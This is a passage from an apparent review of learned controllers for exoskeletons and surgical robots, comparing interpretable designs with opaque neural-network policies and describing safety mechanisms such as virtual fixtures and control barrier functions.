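Ten people whose data had not been used in training then tested the controller. Its estimates had an average R² of 0.83, accounting for about 83% of the variation in the measured moments. The team measured energy use in four activities and leg-joint work in six others. Assistance reduced these measures by 5.3% to 19.7% compared with wearing the exoskeleton while its motors produced no torque.

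Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, developed a hip exoskeleton controller without laboratory experiments on wearers. They simulated a body with 208 muscles wearing the exoskeleton and trained three networks together. One imitated recorded human movement, one coordinated the muscles, and one controlled the exoskeleton and was rewarded for reducing muscle activity. The recordings were ten seconds each of one person walking, running and climbing stairs, and training took eight hours on a single graphics processor. They also varied the simulated bodies at random so that the controller would work for different people.

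The finished controller reads the angle and speed of each thigh over the last 0.03 seconds and outputs a hip torque. With the exoskeleton, eight people used 24.3% less energy walking, 13.1% less running and 15.4% less climbing stairs than without it.

The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues compared walking in their exoskeleton with wearing no device, so the assistance had to make up for the exoskeleton's weight, while the range from Molinaro and colleagues leaves out the energy needed to carry the device. *Estimating human joint moments unifies exoskeleton control, reducing user effort* (Molinaro, Kang and Young, 2024) reports that an earlier hip exoskeleton reduced energy use compared with wearing no device, both on level ground and uphill. Luo and colleagues' energy result is more impressive, but they showed it in three activities, and the moment-estimating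 controller worked across many more.

### Combining simulation with joint moments

Estimating joint moments usually requires developers to record new laboratory data for every new device. Joshi, An and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Design and Validation of a Robotic Knee Exoskeleton* by taking the training data from a simulation. They trained a network to make a simulated leg with nine muscles reproduce squats from an open dataset, which gave them the knee moment at every instant. They then trained a second network to estimate that moment from the knee angle and the turning speeds of the thigh and shank, which the exoskeleton can measure. The motor applies a scaled and delayed copy of the estimate, up to 18 newton-metres. The team set the scale and delay for each wearer but recorded no training data on the device.

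Seven healthy men squatted with and without the exoskeleton. With it, the peak biological moment at the knee fell by 21.5%, from 81.9 to 64.3 newton-metres, and peak activity in one of the main thigh muscles fell by 26.7%. The muscle measurement is the better evidence because Joshi and colleagues calculated the biological moment by subtracting the torque they had commanded, and the straps may not have passed all of it on to the leg. The men also squatted about 7 degrees less deeply with the device, which may account for some of the reduction.

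In *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, Park, Song and Kang (2026) trained a hip controller without giving the simulated person any recorded movement to imitate. They instead restricted its muscles to ten patterns in which leg muscles tend to activate together, extracted from measurements of people walking. The policy therefore chose ten values for each leg instead of controlling 40 muscles separately. The reward also penalised falls, muscle effort and knee loads above three times body weight.

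That policy used information no exoskeleton can measure, such as the force in every muscle. The team therefore trained a smaller network to reproduce its hip torques from one gyroscope signal at the thigh. In simulation, the assistance reduced average muscle activity by 1.1% on level ground and 3.4% uphill. Five people then wore the physical exoskeleton. Its torque had a correlation with the simulated pattern of 0.98 uphill, 0.83 on level ground and 0.66 downhill. The controller thus behaved roughly as it had in simulation, but the team did not measure whether it made walking easier.

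You and Zhou tested their simulated controller on recordings, released by Molinaro and colleagues, of nine people wearing an exoskeleton with its assistance off. If the controller had learned realistic mechanics, its torque should rise and fall with the measured joint moment. Across nine combinations of speed and slope, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 at the hip but only from 0.27 to 0.76 at the knee. Correlation measures shape and timing but not size, so a controller could score well and still push much too hard. When You and Zhou ran the level-ground controller on the ramp recordings, it kept the general pattern but gave too little torque.

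### Training for impaired bodies

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers*, trained controllers for simulated people with weak muscles. They began with a healthy simulated body of 90 muscles, which learned to reproduce one person's joint angles and joint moments during walking and running. The reward for matching the joint angles was

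$$r = e^{-k\sum_i(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2}$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the recorded angle of joint $i$ and $\theta_i$ the simulated one. With $k$ at 2, a body with ten joint angles each wrong by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) scores 0.82 out of 1. When the team added the exoskeleton, they lowered $k$ to 0.4, so the same body scores 0.96, and made the penalty for energy use ten times as heavy. The simulated person could then depart further from the recorded gait if doing so saved energy.

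To simulate an impairment, the team limited either the calf muscles or the thigh-lifting muscles on one side of the body to 5% of their normal maximum excitation. The exoskeleton learned to help mainly the weak side. The table shows how much the exoskeleton reduced the simulated person's energy use compared with walking without it.

| Walking speed (metres per second) | Weak calf muscles, ankle exoskeleton | Weak hip flexors, hip exoskeleton |
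|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| 1.2 | 3.7% | 11.7% |
| 1.8 | 10.5% | 13.4% |

When the simulated healthy body walked, the hip exoskeleton reduced energy use by only 1.5% and the knee exoskeleton by 1.9%, while the ankle exoskeleton increased it by 0.7%. If the simulation is right, people with weak muscles have much more to gain. Nobody has checked this on patients, since the team tried only the healthy-body hip controller on a physical device. Three healthy men used 6.9% less energy on average with its assistance on than off. The standard deviation was 6.4 percentage points, so three people are too few to tell whether the typical saving is large or close to zero.

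### What a joint moment lets engineers check

An engineer can check a controller's estimate of a joint moment against what is physically plausible. The men in Joshi and colleagues' study produced about 82 newton-metres at the knee in an unassisted squat. If a controller estimated 250 newton-metres for a similar man squatting at the same pace, the engineer would know the estimate was wrong without understanding the network.

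The estimate also makes it easier to trace a fault. Suppose the hip motor in Molinaro and colleagues' exoskeleton jerks unexpectedly. If the log shows an absurd estimate just before the jerk, the fault is in the network or its sensors. If the estimate was sensible but the command was not 20% of it, the fault is in the code that follows. Luo and colleagues' controller computes torque directly from thigh movement, so its log contains no such estimate to check.

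Engineers can still compare the torque from a controller like that with biological moments, as You and Zhou did, but a mismatch is harder to interpret. The hip torque from Park and colleagues' learned policy peaked 103 to 166 milliseconds later than the biological moment. This delay may be a fault or an advantage, since Molinaro and colleagues deliberately delayed their hip assistance by 100 milliseconds to let the motor do more useful work.

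Plausibility checks catch only gross errors. An estimate of 50 newton-metres looks as plausible as the true value of 30, and detecting the error requires cameras and force plates, which aren't available on the street. The estimate also gives only the net torque at the joint. If muscles on both sides of the knee tense at once, the estimate can be correct and near zero even though the joint is heavily loaded. A model of the separate muscles could reveal that load.

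The network that produces the estimate is still a black box, and Molinaro and colleagues say it could therefore produce large errors and the wrong assistance. They examined about 10 million estimates and found that large errors were uncommon. The errors had a standard deviation of 7.8% of the full range of moments at the hip and 6.6% at the knee. Three people then tried eight new tasks that the team had designed to be unlike the training data, such as burpees and a mock basketball shot, and R² at the hip ranged from 0.24 to 0.92. Biomechanics helps explain the poor results afterwards. For instance, a person doing a burpee puts weight on the hands. But an engineer could not have predicted the 0.24 by inspecting the network. Knowing what the output means helps people notice and trace failures more than it helps them predict failures.

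The estimator can sometimes be transparent. *Exoskeleton gait training on real-world terrain improves spatiotemporal performance in cerebral palsy* describes an ankle exoskeleton that estimates the ankle moment from a force sensor under the foot and assists in proportion to it. An engineer can understand the estimate because the force under the front of the foot, multiplied by its distance from the ankle, gives most of the moment. At the hip, the moment also depends on the position and acceleration of the whole leg, so a single force sensor is much less informative.

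### Grey-box models

A grey-box model has a structure that comes from theory and parameters that come from patients' data. Liew, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation*, recommend such models where data are scarce, because the theory supplies part of what a neural network would have to learn from examples. They describe one that predicts how arm function changes with therapy after a stroke. A simplified model of this kind is

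$$x_{t+1} = (1-d)\,x_t + g\,u_t$$

where $x_t$ is the improvement the patient has kept at week $t$, $u_t$ the hours of therapy that week, $g$ the gain per hour and $d$ the share of the improvement lost each week. A patient with a $d$ of 0.02 keeps 82% of the improvement after ten weeks without therapy, and one with a $d$ of 0.1 keeps 35%. A therapist who sees the higher value has a reason to schedule booster sessions.

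Liew and colleagues say that grey-box models often predict less accurately than black-box ones because they rely on overly simple assumptions. The formula above assumes that the tenth hour of therapy in a week helps as much as the first, and that a patient forgets at the same rate a month after the stroke as a year after. A neural network can do without these assumptions, but it needs data from many more patients to learn the actual relationships.

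Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, are more optimistic about interpretable models. Spasticity is involuntary muscle overactivity after damage to the brain or spinal cord, which makes a limb resist being stretched. They reviewed 22 studies, with 1,114 participants, that used AI to detect, grade or predict spasticity. Eight studies used models that the reviewers class as interpretable, with accuracies of 74% to 96%, and ten used black-box models, with accuracies of 87% to 95%. They conclude that high performance does not require a black box, though they acknowledge that differences between the studies limit the comparison.

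Those differences matter because the 96% came from a set of fuzzy rules (if-then rules that allow degrees of truth) that distinguished 8 stroke patients from 16 healthy people, which is easier than grading the severity of a patient's spasticity. The researchers also did not use cross-validation, the usual check that a model works on data it was not fitted to. The review counts k-nearest neighbours as interpretable too, while noting its limited transparency. This method simply grades a patient by finding the most similar earlier recordings, but if each recording has 25 features, as in one of the studies, a clinician cannot easily see why two recordings count as similar.

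Apart from the k-nearest-neighbours models, only two interpretable models that graded severity have accuracy figures. A decision tree from 1998 scored 74% and a linear model scored 84%, while the black-box models that graded severity scored 87% to 95%. Two results from different patients and different grading tasks are too few to establish whether interpretable models are less accurate. On continuous severity scores, a model built on fuzzy rules had the best fit in the review (an R² of 0.96), in a study of 15 people.

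All 22 studies had a high risk of bias, and none tested its model on an independent group of patients. Nearly all also treated scores on the Modified Ashworth Scale as the correct answers. A clinician assigns these scores by moving the patient's limb and rating the resistance, and different clinicians often give different scores. A model can therefore agree with the scale without measuring spasticity well, and the inconsistent scores can hide real differences between models.

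Molinaro and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because both methods estimated the same people's moments in the same movements. They compared their network with a simpler method that used an average moment curve for each repetitive activity, such as walking, and a spring-and-damper formula for activities such as squatting. They gave the simpler method perfect knowledge of the activity and the phase of the stride, which no real controller has. The network was still significantly more accurate in 12 of 19 activities at the hip and 13 of 19 at the knee, and the simpler method was not significantly better in any. For premise 4, this is evidence that following a simple formula reduces accuracy when one device has to cover many activities. It does not show how much the lost accuracy matters for safety, and the team did not test a full musculoskeletal model, which might have done better than the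 simpler method.

### How domain knowledge can mislead

A controller can learn its task perfectly in a simulator that models the body inaccurately. You and Zhou suggest that their controller did worse at the knee partly because their simulated knee is a simple hinge, while the bones of a real knee also slide against each other. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control of a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton for Squat Assistance*, the simulated wearer's muscles never actively contracted. The paper argues that this makes the robot's task harder, since a person with good muscle control would tend to reduce the forces on the straps. But a patient with spasticity may push against the robot through muscle contractions that the simulation did not include.

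The simulated device can be wrong too. Choi and colleagues assumed that all of the motor's torque reaches the hip, but on the physical exoskeleton they had to multiply the torque by 1.5 to make up for losses. On Park and colleagues' device, one of the three gyroscope signals had a correlation of only 0.55 with its simulated counterpart, and the other two had negative correlations. Joshi and colleagues found that the cuffs on an early prototype let the device rotate around the leg, which corrupted the sensor signals and weakened the assistance. A simulation that fixes the sensors firmly to the bones would not reveal that problem.

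Most of this knowledge comes from healthy people, as do the settings of many hand-written controllers. Luo and colleagues say that their controller is not directly applicable to people with impaired gait. Assistance proportional to the wearer's own moment can also increase the difference between the legs if one is weak. If the strong hip produces 60 newton-metres and the weak one 20, then 20% assistance adds 12 newton-metres to the strong side and 4 to the weak side, so the difference grows from 40 to 48. Proportional assistance can still be useful to patients, as Molinaro and colleagues note that an ankle exoskeleton of this type has lowered energy use in people with cerebral palsy. Whether it suits a particular patient depends on whether the weak leg needs slightly more of the moment it already produces or a different kind of assistance.

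Simulating an impairment only partly solves this. *Robust walking control of a lower limb rehabilitation exoskeleton* tested a controller on simulated people with muscle weakness, paralysis of all four limbs and weakness on one side. Choi and colleagues simulated impaired bodies with weak muscles, but without the stiffness, spasticity or delayed muscle signals that often accompany weakness after a stroke. These simulated bodies also learn to imitate one healthy person's gait, which raises the same problem as the healthy reference paths in LOPES II.

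A penalty can enforce a rule that is false for the wearer. Choi and colleagues penalised assistance that differed between the left and right legs for healthy users, but set the penalty's weight to zero for the impaired bodies, because someone with one weak leg needs uneven help. They also criticise earlier controllers that were rewarded for adding energy at the hip. The same reward could be wrong at the knee, which mostly absorbs energy in walking and running. Park and colleagues penalised sideways hip movement, partly to stop the simulated person from swinging a leg outward. This penalty is reasonable for healthy walkers but not for stroke survivors who walk safely with that swing.

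Even penalizing energy use, which most people would accept, can conflict with safety. A person who is afraid of falling may take short, wide steps that use extra energy, and a controller trained only to save energy is not rewarded for supporting those steps.

A physical therapist could spot many false rules about the body by reading the list of penalties before training starts, since each penalty is a short formula with a stated purpose. After training, a false rule is spread across the network's weights, and the therapist would have to recognise it from the way the patient walks.

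## Surgical robots: explicit plans and learned policies compared

Premise 4, that interpretable design is worth the loss in performance, is hardest to defend for soft-tissue surgery, where explicit models work least well. Two research robots developed with the engineer Axel Krieger take opposite approaches. STAR sews from a geometric plan that a person has approved, while SRT-H runs on neural networks trained on demonstrations.

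### STAR's suture plan

*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) rejoined the two ends of a cut intestine through small openings in the abdomen. The join can leak if the stitches are uneven. A surgeon first cut the intestine, hung the two ends with temporary stitches and fixed fluorescent markers to the corners. One robotic arm held a motorised suturing tool and another held two cameras. One camera tracked the markers in near-infrared light, which works even through a layer of blood, and the other measured the three-dimensional shape of the tissue surface.

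From these measurements, software produced two plans for a row of stitches 3 millimetres apart, one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. For each stitch, it placed a virtual box the size of the tool on the measured surface and warned the operator if the tool was likely to hit tissue. The operator chose a plan and the robot carried it out. After every stitch the robot took a new image, and if any marker had moved by more than 3 millimetres, it prompted the operator to start a new plan.

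The robot also had to time its movements to the patient's breathing. It set off at

$$t_{\text{start}} = nT - \frac{d}{v}$$

where $T$ is the length of a breath, $d$ the distance to the tissue, $v$ the tool's average speed, and $n$ the number of the first breath whose end the tool can still reach in time. At 14 breaths a minute, $T$ is 4.3 seconds. A tool that is 20 millimetres away and moves at 10 millimetres a second needs 2 seconds, so it starts 2.3 seconds into the breath. The needle then fires in the pause at the end of the next breath. The tissue lies still for about 1.1 seconds, and the needle needs 0.5.

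STAR did have an opaque component, a neural network trained on 9,294 examples that decided whether the tissue was moving. In tests on artificial tissue, it was right 91.5% of the time, versus 75.8% for the better of two simpler methods that compared successive images. But the network answered only one yes-or-no question, and a person watching the screen could check the answer.

The operator could see where every stitch would go before the needle touched the tissue, and why the robot called for a new plan. But the plan covered only geometry, and nobody could see how hard the tool was pulling. The software could not calculate the force at the tip because the force sensor, mounted at the robot's end of the tool, supplied only six measurements, while at least seven unknown forces and torques acted on the tool.

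### STAR's results against surgeons

On artificial intestine, STAR completed five joins. Four surgeons did the same job both with a da Vinci robot and with hand-held laparoscopic instruments.

| | STAR | Surgeons, da Vinci | Surgeons, hand-held instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Variation in stitch spacing, relative to the average | 26% | 41% | 45% |
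| Average time (minutes) | 55 | 32 | 51 |

STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. For the others, the operator moved the tool by about 3 millimetres on average and restarted the robot. An earlier version, used in open surgery, placed 58% without adjustment. The team had since added separate functions such as breathing detection and collision prediction, but the two figures come from different conditions.

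Replanning and supervision took about 20 minutes per join. Without them, STAR would have needed about 36 minutes, close to the surgeons' time on the da Vinci. The design therefore made STAR slower, partly because of the human checks that made it easy to supervise.

The results in live animals were weaker. STAR operated on four pigs, and a surgeon operated on one by hand for comparison. For safety, the operator now had to approve each firing of the needle. STAR placed 66% of 86 stitches correctly on the first attempt and took 62 minutes on average, while the surgeon placed 57% of 21 correctly and took 26 minutes. A week later, the team tested the joins under pressure, up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached the limit, but STAR's other two gave way at 0.12 and 0.23. Five animals are too few to show which method is safer, but these two failures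 are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the robot could match expert surgeons in making leak-free joins.

Saeidi and colleagues could explain many of the missed stitches. In the pigs, almost half of the misses were at corners. Sometimes swollen tissue did not fit into the tool's jaw, and sometimes the tool bent where it passed through the abdominal wall. The team proposed a sensor in the jaw to confirm that both layers of tissue are inside before the needle fires. Premise 1 calls for this kind of tracing and repair. The failures were harder to foresee, because the suture plan did not show the swelling or the bending, and the team learned about both by operating.

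### SRT-H, step by step

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, automated one phase of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon closes the duct and the artery with clips and cuts them. The robot was a da Vinci fitted with extra cameras on its wrists. It used no markers, no three-dimensional scanner and no written plan. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes how its two networks work together:

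1. Every 3 seconds, the high-level network takes in the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body.
2. It outputs the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube", a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a corrective instruction chosen from 18 kinds of movement.
3. If the flag is off, the task goes to the low-level network. If it is on, the corrective instruction goes there instead.
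4. The low-level network combines the instruction with the camera images and outputs about 2 seconds of instrument movement.

Both networks learned by imitation. The training set contained about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, according to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover. These recordings address the drift common in imitation learning. *ImitateCholec*, an open dataset of the same procedure that includes recoveries, contains about 20 hours of recordings from 34 operations.

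The team then tested the robot on eight new pig gallbladders outside the body. It completed all 17 tasks on each one without intervention, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools. Eight successes are too few to show that failures are rare. The robot corrected itself six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science. In one case the clip applier had closed in on both tubes, and a corrective instruction redirected it to one. The robot also handled changes to its starting position and the addition of a dye that looked like blood, according to The Robot Report.

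The high-level network chose the right next task 97% of the time, set the correction flag properly 95% of the time and picked the right correction 70% of the time. If the robot had chosen each of the 17 tasks only once, with a 97% chance of being right each time, it would have got through the whole sequence in only about 60% of operations:

$$0.97^{17} \approx 0.60$$

It did better because it chooses an instruction again every 3 seconds, so it can replace a bad one before the robot has gone far wrong. The robot can recover from a missed grasp this way, but it cannot undo a cut.

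In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments less and more smoothly than an expert surgeon did, but took about 41% longer. The team had altered the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the surgeon work on the same tissue afterwards. The comparison therefore covers only movement and does not show whose clips would have held. Unlike tissue in a patient, the tissue also did not bleed or move with breathing.

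### What the instructions show a surgeon

SRT-H gives instructions, such as "place second clip on left tube", slowly enough for a supervising surgeon to follow them and object. According to the project page, it is important that people can steer such a robot, for example by speaking a correction. Krieger told Science Friday that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and finish by hand. Nobody needed to do so in the eight operations, so they do not show how often a surgeon would notice a wrong instruction in time.

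SRT-H's instructions are more likely to be part of its decisions than the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, the household robot model whose performance hardly changed when researchers replaced that text with gibberish. In SRT-H, the instruction is an input to the low-level network that moves the instruments. But that network also receives camera images, and it might perform the usual next step regardless of the instruction. Researchers could check this with a similar substitution test.

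The instructions don't explain how the robot identifies anatomy, and the worst mistakes in this operation begin with misidentification. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries. In 97% of them, the main cause was that the surgeon mistook the common bile duct, which drains the liver, for the cystic duct, which leads to the gallbladder. Poor technical skill accounted for the other 3%. An instruction to clip the "left tube" refers to a position in the image, so a surgeon who reads it cannot tell whether the network can distinguish the two ducts. The surgeon can identify the ducts on the screen independently, but the same visual illusion may mislead both the surgeon and the network.

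Surgeons have an explicit standard for this step, the critical view of safety, which requires them to identify the anatomy conclusively before they cut. In audits of operation videos, they achieved it in only 9% to 16% of procedures. A robot that had to show it had met this standard before clipping would give its supervisor much more useful information than one that only named its next task. SRT-H has not been tested on meeting the standard, because its 17 tasks start after someone has exposed the duct and the artery.

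The team also tested a version of SRT-H without the hierarchy, in which a single network turned images directly into movement. They report that the hierarchy made the robot better at recovering from bad positions. This is evidence that a readable intermediate step need not reduce performance. However, both versions consist of neural networks that no one can follow, so the test does not compare an interpretable robot with an opaque one. The improvement may also have come from the corrective labels that people added to the demonstrations, which taught the high-level network when and how to recover, rather than from the readability of the intermediate step.

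### Learned policies limited to named steps

Several designs from 2026 go further than SRT-H by placing written rules between the network and the instruments. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for injecting a drug beneath the retina. The needle aims from outside the eye, then enters and advances to the target. It may move and turn freely while it aims, but once it has lined up, any sideways movement could cause damage, so only motion along the line should be possible.

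The network outputs five numbers, $b$, at each step. An "action contract" turns them into a permitted action:

$$a = \mu_\phi \odot \text{clip}(b,\ \ell_\phi,\ u_\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ is the current phase, and the clip function keeps each number between a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $u$. The mask $\mu$ multiplies each result by 1 if the phase permits that kind of movement and by 0 otherwise. Suppose the network outputs 0.3 for sideways movement and 0.8 for forward movement during the final advance. The mask turns the 0.3 into 0, and the limits keep the needle from advancing more than 150 micrometres in one step. In the last 35 micrometres, the needle is not allowed to move forward.

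The team ran the same trained network with and without the contract on 1,500 simulated eyes.

| Share of attempts | Network alone | Same network with contract |
|---|---|---|
| Finished aiming | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Completed the procedure | 12.3% | 90.5% |
| Ended within 35 micrometres of the target | 11.7% | 64.8% |
| Triggered a fatal-error flag | 3.3% | 0% |

With the contract, every attempt that finished aiming also completed the procedure, partly because the simulation left out tissue, sensor errors and the robot's own dynamics. In the simulation, a needle that can only move forward along the correct line has little chance to go wrong, but a real eye might move after the robot has fixed the line. Even with the contract, the needle was not accurate enough to reach the target every time. A fuller version of the system, with separately trained outputs for each phase, completed 94.3% of attempts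 but did not end within 35 micrometres of the target any more often.

The record of each command helped trace faults. You and colleagues replayed 96,350 commands from the log and reproduced all of them exactly. They then planted 2,496 violations of the rules. They could locate none of these knowing only how the injection ended, 44% with the final command, and all of them with the full record, from the network's output to the finished command. But the planted faults all involved the written rules. If the network aims at the wrong place, the record will show the error but not its cause, and the team acknowledges that the audit does not interpret the network.

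Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArthroCut*, took a similar approach to knee replacement, where a saw has to make six flat cuts so that the implant fits. They retrained a general vision-language model on recordings of 21 operations. The model takes in the patient's scans, live video and the tracked positions of the bones and the saw, and outputs MOVE, ALIGN and CUT commands with numerical values. Software blocks any CUT that does not follow a valid ALIGN. A surgeon can read each command and compare it with the plan, but cannot see why the model produced those numbers, and a correctly formed and ordered command can still put the saw in the wrong place.

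In seven runs on an artificial knee, 86% of the cuts succeeded, with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. Four of the six cuts succeeded every time. The other two, including the cut across the top of the shinbone, succeeded in four runs out of seven, so at most four of the seven knees had all six cuts right. Lu and colleagues gave five other learned policies the same grammar, and they did far worse. The difference came mainly from the live video and tracking data, without which the model's average success fell to 12%. Because all the policies used the same grammar, the experiment doesn't show whether readable commands help or hurt.

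The same division of labour can work for simpler jobs. *SurgeCount* (2026) applies it to counting surgical sponges, which a team must do before closing a wound so that none is left inside. A person writes the counting procedure, a general-purpose learned policy moves the sponges, and checks between steps determine whether the robot may continue. If a check fails, the robot releases the sponge and returns, using movements it has already learned.

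### Does an interpretable surgical robot perform worse?

None of these studies compares an interpretable robot with an opaque one on the same surgical task, so the evidence on premise 4 is indirect. SRT-H's higher percentage does not show that the learned robot is better than STAR. STAR's 83% counts stitches that needed no adjustment, while SRT-H's 100% counts whole procedures in which the robot could correct itself. The tasks also differed, since STAR sewed while SRT-H clipped and cut. *SutureBot* (2025), a benchmark for robotic suturing, describes SRT-H's tasks as notably less dexterous than suturing.

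Learned policies still do poorly at suturing. In *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026), a surgical model called GR00T-H sewed a silicone pad with an ordinary needle. It succeeded at 54% of the individual steps on average, compared with 30% for a more general robot model, and few attempts by any of the models completed the whole sequence. Explicit planning may be why STAR did better, but its mechanical needle-driving tool, the markers on the tissue, its three-dimensional camera or the operator who corrected its misses could also account for the gap.

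STAR's dependence on that equipment is a drawback. The robot works only if someone has arranged the tissue within a certain region, and Saeidi and colleagues say that markers are difficult to get approved for long-term implantation in patients. To avoid markers, the team trained neural networks to find the corners of the intestine in ordinary camera images, using 25 frames of artificial tissue. If STAR relied on those networks, its plan would still be readable, but an opaque model would choose the plan's starting points. An interpretable planner that has to work without markers is likely to need opaque vision, so a requirement that applied only to planning would leave out a growing part of the robot.

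The retinal injection study is the best-controlled evidence because it tested the same network with and without explicit rules. The rules made it perform much better, at least in simulation. This is compatible with Blackman and Veerapen's inequality, because the trained network was far from the best possible model. Shahid and colleagues similarly conclude from the available comparisons that hierarchical systems can outperform single policies on long surgical tasks. These results support a weak version of premise 4, that dividing an operation into named steps and enforcing rules on each need not reduce performance. Fiazza and Fiorini's principles would need a stronger version, because they exclude black-box methods from the finished robot. The results do not support that version, since a neural network still chooses the movement within each step.

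The stronger version is more plausible for bone. Lu and colleagues write that commercial orthopaedic robots, which follow planned paths, can achieve high geometric accuracy but adapt little during the operation. They did not test ArthroCut, their learned system, against such a robot. ArthroCut completed at most four of seven knees, so it has yet to show any advantage that would justify giving up a path the surgeon can check in advance.

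To compare the two approaches on soft tissue, researchers would need to test a STAR-like planner and a learned policy on the same kind of intestine, with the same suturing tool, cameras and human help, and measure leaks and tissue damage as well as speed. Until someone does this, a regulator who required interpretable planning for bowel surgery would not know whether the requirement deprived patients of better surgical results or only of faster surgery.

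## Safety limits, monitors and testing around an opaque controller

Developers who expect a neural network to handle soft tissue better than an explicit plan can leave the network opaque. To restrict its effects, they can put hard limits on the robot's movements, run separate software to detect problems, and test the whole system many times. If these measures make a robot safe enough, premise 2 is wrong, because the people responsible for the robot would not need to understand how it decides.

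### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is a software boundary that a surgical tool may not cross. The simplest is a flat wall. If $p$ is a point on the wall, $n$ a unit vector pointing to the permitted side, and $x$ the position of the tool's tip, then each small movement $\Delta x$ has to satisfy

$$n \cdot (x + \Delta x - p) \ge 0$$

*Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) describes software that keeps the tip of a robot's tool from crossing a virtual wall. At every control step, the software looks for the allowed movement closest to the requested one. If the tip is 1 millimetre from the wall and the request is to move 3 millimetres toward the wall and 2 along it, the robot moves 1 millimetre toward the wall and 2 along it. The calculation is the same whether the request comes from a surgeon's hand or a neural network. Since organs aren't flat, the boundary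 is a mesh, a surface of small triangles fitted to the anatomy.

A fixture protects only what someone has included in it. In *Active Constraints using Vector Field Inequalities for Surgical Robots* (2018), a simulated robot without fixtures knocked its tool shafts together and hit the edges of the workspace. Constraining only the shafts stopped them from colliding, but the tool still hit the edges. The robot avoided every collision only when the researchers applied all the constraints.

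The boundary also has to move with the tissue. *Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019) found that an older type of constraint let the tool stray 5.27 millimetres from a moving plane, which is a large error in an infant.

### Control barrier functions

A plain wall lets the tool arrive at full speed, so a short delay in the software can carry it through. A control barrier function slows the tool down as it approaches. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. Engineers choose a quantity $h$ that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit, and require every command to satisfy

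$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the system may use up its remaining margin. A safety filter enforces the condition by changing the policy's proposed command only as much as necessary (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026).

Suppose a tool is 5 millimetres from a blood vessel and must stay at least 2 millimetres away. Then $h$ is 5 − 2 = 3 millimetres. If the tool heads straight for the vessel at speed $v$, $h$ shrinks at that speed, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha$ at 2 per second,

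$$v \le 2 \times 3 = 6 \text{ millimetres a second}$$

If the policy commands 10 millimetres a second towards the vessel, the filter cuts the speed to 6 and does not change any sideways movement. The limit falls as the tool gets closer. After one second at the highest permitted speed, $h$ has fallen to 0.4 millimetres and the limit to 0.8 millimetres a second. With $\alpha$ at 5, the initial limit would be 15, and the filter would not reduce the commanded speed until the tool was 4 millimetres from the vessel.

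In theory, a system that uses such a filter and starts within the safe region never leaves that region, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) explains. Like a passivity proof, this guarantee requires no knowledge of how the policy works, but it does require that a permitted command always exists. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) that safety limits and motor limits can conflict. If the vessel in the example moved toward the tool at 8 millimetres a second, the tool would have to retreat at 2 millimetres a second or more. If its motors could move it at only 1 millimetre a second, no command would satisfy the condition.

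The basic condition also assumes that the command directly affects how fast $h$ changes. A motor command that sets a force affects speed only after a moment, and this is relevant to exoskeletons and prostheses because their controllers mostly command torque. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the more complex barrier functions that such systems need.

A filter can also leave a robot stuck. If the policy directs the robot straight at an obstacle, the filter may block the whole movement, and the policy then outputs the same command again. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows simulated systems stopping at the edge of an obstacle in this way, and reduces the problem by training the policy together with its filter.

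### Errors in the anatomical model

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the robot's model of the anatomy. Suppose the model places the vessel 2 millimetres too far away, so the true distance in the example is 3 millimetres, not 5. The true $h$ is then 1 millimetre and the safe speed is 2 millimetres a second, a third of what the filter allows. The filter would also let the tool approach until the modelled gap was 2 millimetres, at which point the tool would be touching the vessel. An investigator reading the log would still find that every command had satisfied the condition.

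If engineers know that the model is never wrong by more than 2 millimetres, they can subtract those 2 millimetres from $h$ as well. The speed limit becomes 2 millimetres a second, which is safe even in the worst case, but the tool can no longer come within 4 millimetres of where the model places the vessel. Disturbances such as an unexpected push also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that the system then stays within a region that extends somewhat past the intended safe limit.

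A larger safety margin does not help when the robot has to touch tissue next to the structure it must avoid. A robot removing a gallbladder must be allowed to reach the cystic duct to clip it, while the common bile duct stays inside a forbidden region. If the vision software confuses the two ducts, as surgeons do in most bile duct injuries, the safety filter will block the robot from the cystic duct and let it clip the common bile duct.

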